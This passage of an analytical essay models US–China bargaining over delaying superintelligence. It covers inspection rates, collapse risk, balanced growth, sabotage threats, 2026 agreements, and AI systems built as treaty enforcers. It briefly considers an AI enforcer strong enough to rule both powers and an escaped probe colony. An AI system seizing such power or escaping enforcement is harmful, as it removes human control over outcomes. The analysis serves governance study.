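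Adding safety research to the agreement helps a little. Gan supposes that also requiring the follower to match the leader's safety work would lower the risk of a mutual pause from 10% to 6.8%. The governments in the main example could then cooperate for 25.5 months. For the linear valuer, the detection rate needed at the start would fall only from 70% to about 67%.

Could inspectors achieve such rates? Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* argues that controlling the supply of AI chips would be easy, because only a few companies can design them and only a few factories can make them. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide. Katzke and Futerman make a similar point about building new data centres. They also think inspectors could check for a superintelligence project without learning many military secrets, whereas the risk of exposing such secrets usually makes arms control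 difficult. They acknowledge this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, raised the same worry. One reader wanted each country to station officials in the other's laboratories and restrict publication. Another replied that if those laboratories discovered an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know the method, and either could use it in secret. Only fear of losing control would then deter them, and it would have to be very strong to deter a linear valuer with a half share.

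### Settlements that may collapse

Forethought points out that if a deal is attractive enough, both parties can accept some chance that it fails, especially if they can recover what they staked.

How attractive it needs to be depends on what happens after a collapse. Suppose racing now is worth 0.4 to a party, the agreement has a 70% chance of holding, and the settlement carries no risk of its own. If the agreement collapses, the party is left in a position worth 0.14. It should sign when

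0.7s + 0.3 × 0.14 ≥ 0.4,

which means that it needs a share of about 51%, compared with 40% if the deal were certain to hold.

That can be enough to rule out a deal. If a collapse would leave two evenly matched rivals with 0.14 each, each needs 51% and no split satisfies both. A collapse might be that bad if they resumed racing in a panic, with a 72% risk of catastrophe. The rivals could agree to an equal split only if the deal had at least a 72% chance of holding.

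But the 0.14 may have a different cause. Suppose that after a collapse, one party would have a 20% chance of winning a race with a 30% risk of catastrophe. Its position is again worth 0.14, but its rival's is worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The rival should then accept as little as about 33%, so both could agree to any split that gives the more vulnerable party between 51% and 67%. The vulnerable party needs a larger share to compensate for the risk that the deal will fail.

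If a collapse would only return both parties to the race they could have had at the start, the chance of collapse doesn't affect whether they should sign. Each should accept any share above 40%, even if the deal is likely to fail. If the pause had produced enough safety research to make the later race worth 0.45, a 38% share would be enough.

Much of the argument about a long pause is over which of these situations would follow it. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that a complete and permanent pause will almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that the race might then resume in worse geopolitical circumstances. It also warns that a longer pause gives a secret project more time to succeed. The AI Futures Project prefers its Plan A, in which the two countries keep developing AI slowly under inspection, pause in 2035 at about the level of top human experts, and restart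 in 2040. One commenter thinks the group expects this treaty to fail eventually too and favours slowing down mainly so that safety research can get ahead.

The prospect of collapse also weakens the incentive to comply. In the first example with inspections, keeping a half share was worth 0.475 and breaking the agreement 0.45. If the settlement has no risk of its own but has a 30% chance of collapsing into a position worth 0.14, keeping it is worth only 0.392. The party now does better by breaking the agreement, so a widespread belief that the deal won't last could cause it to collapse.

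### Growing in step and renegotiating

Forethought's article on early agreements considers several ways to enforce a division of resources between great powers. Its conclusion about whether they would work is uncertain, but more optimistic than not.

Under balanced growth, both powers expand in proportion to their agreed shares and retaliate against small violations. This works only if each can see what the other is doing and no single violation can be decisive. Forethought notes that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the superpowers' defences against nuclear weapons, so that neither could protect itself well enough to attack the other safely. Each AI power might similarly leave itself open to disruption by the other.

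Forethought also requires the parties to be patient enough to care about future cooperation. Longtermists are certainly patient, but that doesn't help if one breach can win everything permanently, because a patient party also values the future winnings. Balanced growth works by keeping each possible gain small. If a party with half of all resources could gain only five percentage points before its rival stopped it, it should comply as long as the attempt carried a 9% risk of losing everything. The plan could still fail if one side can build the decisive technology secretly, which Forethought thinks may be fairly easy.

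The parties could also divide resources in stages. A first agreement might cover only what they could use within 20 years, with a promise to negotiate again before it ended. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth. Forethought thinks the chance to correct mistakes in the first agreement may make the parties more willing to sign.

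The first stage would give a linear valuer little reason to keep the agreement. Twenty years of resources would lie almost entirely within our solar system, and nearly everything it cares about would still be up for negotiation. Forethought warns that whoever was stronger at the deadline would get better terms, so both sides might start racing as it approached. A linear valuer would have more reason than most to race.

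### Machines as guarantors

Governments might also use AI to bind themselves to an agreement. Each could authorize an AI system to retaliate against a breach even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. This would resemble the Soviet "Dead Hand" system for launching nuclear missiles, except that the response would be proportionate to the breach. A government could also install a system that would damage its own side if it cheated.

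Such damage would have to grow with the prize to deter a linear valuer. In the example where breaking the agreement is worth 0.81, the system would have to destroy about 41% of the winnings before a half share became the better choice. Each government would also have to check that the other's system worked as intended, which may be as hard as checking for secret AI projects. A system that could destroy so much might also do so by mistake.

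The two powers could avoid having to trust each other's machines by jointly building an impartial military, controlled by AI that was bound to enforce the treaty. Human enforcers with that much power would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to take over. Forethought suggests that AI enforcers might be tamper-proof and easy to verify, because both sides would design them.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* extends this idea to other stars. Stars are too far apart for anyone to punish a violation after the fact, so every probe would carry a superintelligent guard to stop its colony from seizing others' resources. According to the article, enforcement in each inhabited star system must be completely reliable. A linear valuer could tolerate a few failures if each meant losing only one star system, but an escaped colony could send out probes of its own.

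An enforcer that strong could also rule both powers, which adds to the settlement's risk. If racing is worth 0.4 to each side, an even split is worth less than racing once the settlement's total risk passes 20%. The powers would also have to finish the enforcer before either could win without it, which would leave little time to test it. Forethought worries that human leaders may find the idea too strange to accept.

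### Merged projects and sabotage

If the two powers developed AI together, neither would have a separate project to pull ahead with. Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory is one version of this. Forethought also mentions the European Union, whose early members merged their trade policies and, in many cases, later their currencies, partly to make war between them less likely.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* looks at the organisation that the United States and other countries set up to run communications satellites. It doesn't claim that a multilateral AGI project is the right approach, and it leaves to future work the terms a linear valuer would most want to know: voting shares, the division of benefits and enforcement.

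A merger might also make cheating easier. Both governments would have access to the same discoveries, so either could copy them and continue alone. The laboratory would keep them roughly equal while they cooperated, but it could raise the chance of success for whichever government left first. That risk would be smaller if the project's essential computers were somewhere neither country could seize.

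Threatening sabotage requires less cooperation. Each power would keep the ability to disable the other's AI projects, by cyberattack or by force, and would use it if the other seemed about to win. Forethought cites one such proposal from 2025, called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". In theory, a power would then need a much larger lead before breaking the agreement became worthwhile.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but when the game is played only once, the dominant equilibrium is for both countries to sabotage each other. Sabotage in this model results when cooperation fails, which offers little reassurance that it could protect an agreement.

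The threats could also cause a war by accident. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* argues that people may not recognise the moment when AI becomes decisive until it has passed. If nobody knows where the threshold is, each side has a reason to strike early. Katzke and Futerman add that a government might wrongly expect to contain a limited attack, particularly one without nuclear weapons. They hope that the fear of such a conflict would be enough to enforce a treaty without explicit threats.

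Sabotage makes cheating less likely to succeed but may make the settlement riskier. If it lowers d, the chance that cheating succeeds, from 0.9 to 0.5, breaking the agreement is worth 0.45 to a linear valuer. Keeping a half share is worth more than that only if the settlement risk, including the risk of a mistaken attack, is below 10%.

### What the 2026 agreements divide

None of the main international agreements of 2026 assigns anyone a share of future resources. When Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury Secretary said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to Voice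 of America, but no written statement from the talks included this.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security the same month. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that neither the United States nor China signed it. OpenAI's leaders have proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Such an agreement would restrict what companies build without deciding who gets the benefits.

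More ambitious plans also deal mainly with conduct. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit the scale of AI training, restrict dangerous research and track chips. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Plan A calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes a more modest dialogue in which the two governments would exchange assessments and safety methods without negotiating.

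The exception is a supplement to *AI 2040* on the governance of space. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (2026), the scenario ends with permanent, tradable property rights over cosmic resources, and holdings largely reflect people's wealth before AGI. The supplement suggests distributing 10% of resources at first, another 10% after a century, another 10% after a millennium and so on. It raises the concern that people who expect bargaining power to determine the division will spend the crucial years competing for position instead of reducing risk. The team reportedly kept this material out of the main scenario partly because of how readers in Washington might react.

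Rivals may find it easier to sign an agreement that limits their conduct without deciding who gets the prize. Such an agreement in effect gives each party a share equal to its chance of winning a slower race. A linear valuer should prefer the slower race to a faster one whenever it is safer. But the parties' chances of winning can change after they sign, which also changes their reasons to comply.

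Suppose two rivals sign an agreement when they are level, and one later has an 80% chance of winning. Under the agreement, there is a 5% risk that both get nothing. If it only limits conduct, complying is worth 0.76 to the leader and 0.19 to the laggard. If it also guarantees each of them half, complying is worth 0.475 to both. If a secret breach would be worth 0.72 to the leader and 0.36 to the laggard, the laggard would break the agreement that only limits conduct, and the leader would break the one that guarantees equal shares. No other fixed split would keep both in the agreement, because they would need at least 1.08 between them and the settlement is worth only 0.95. They would need better inspections for any split to last.
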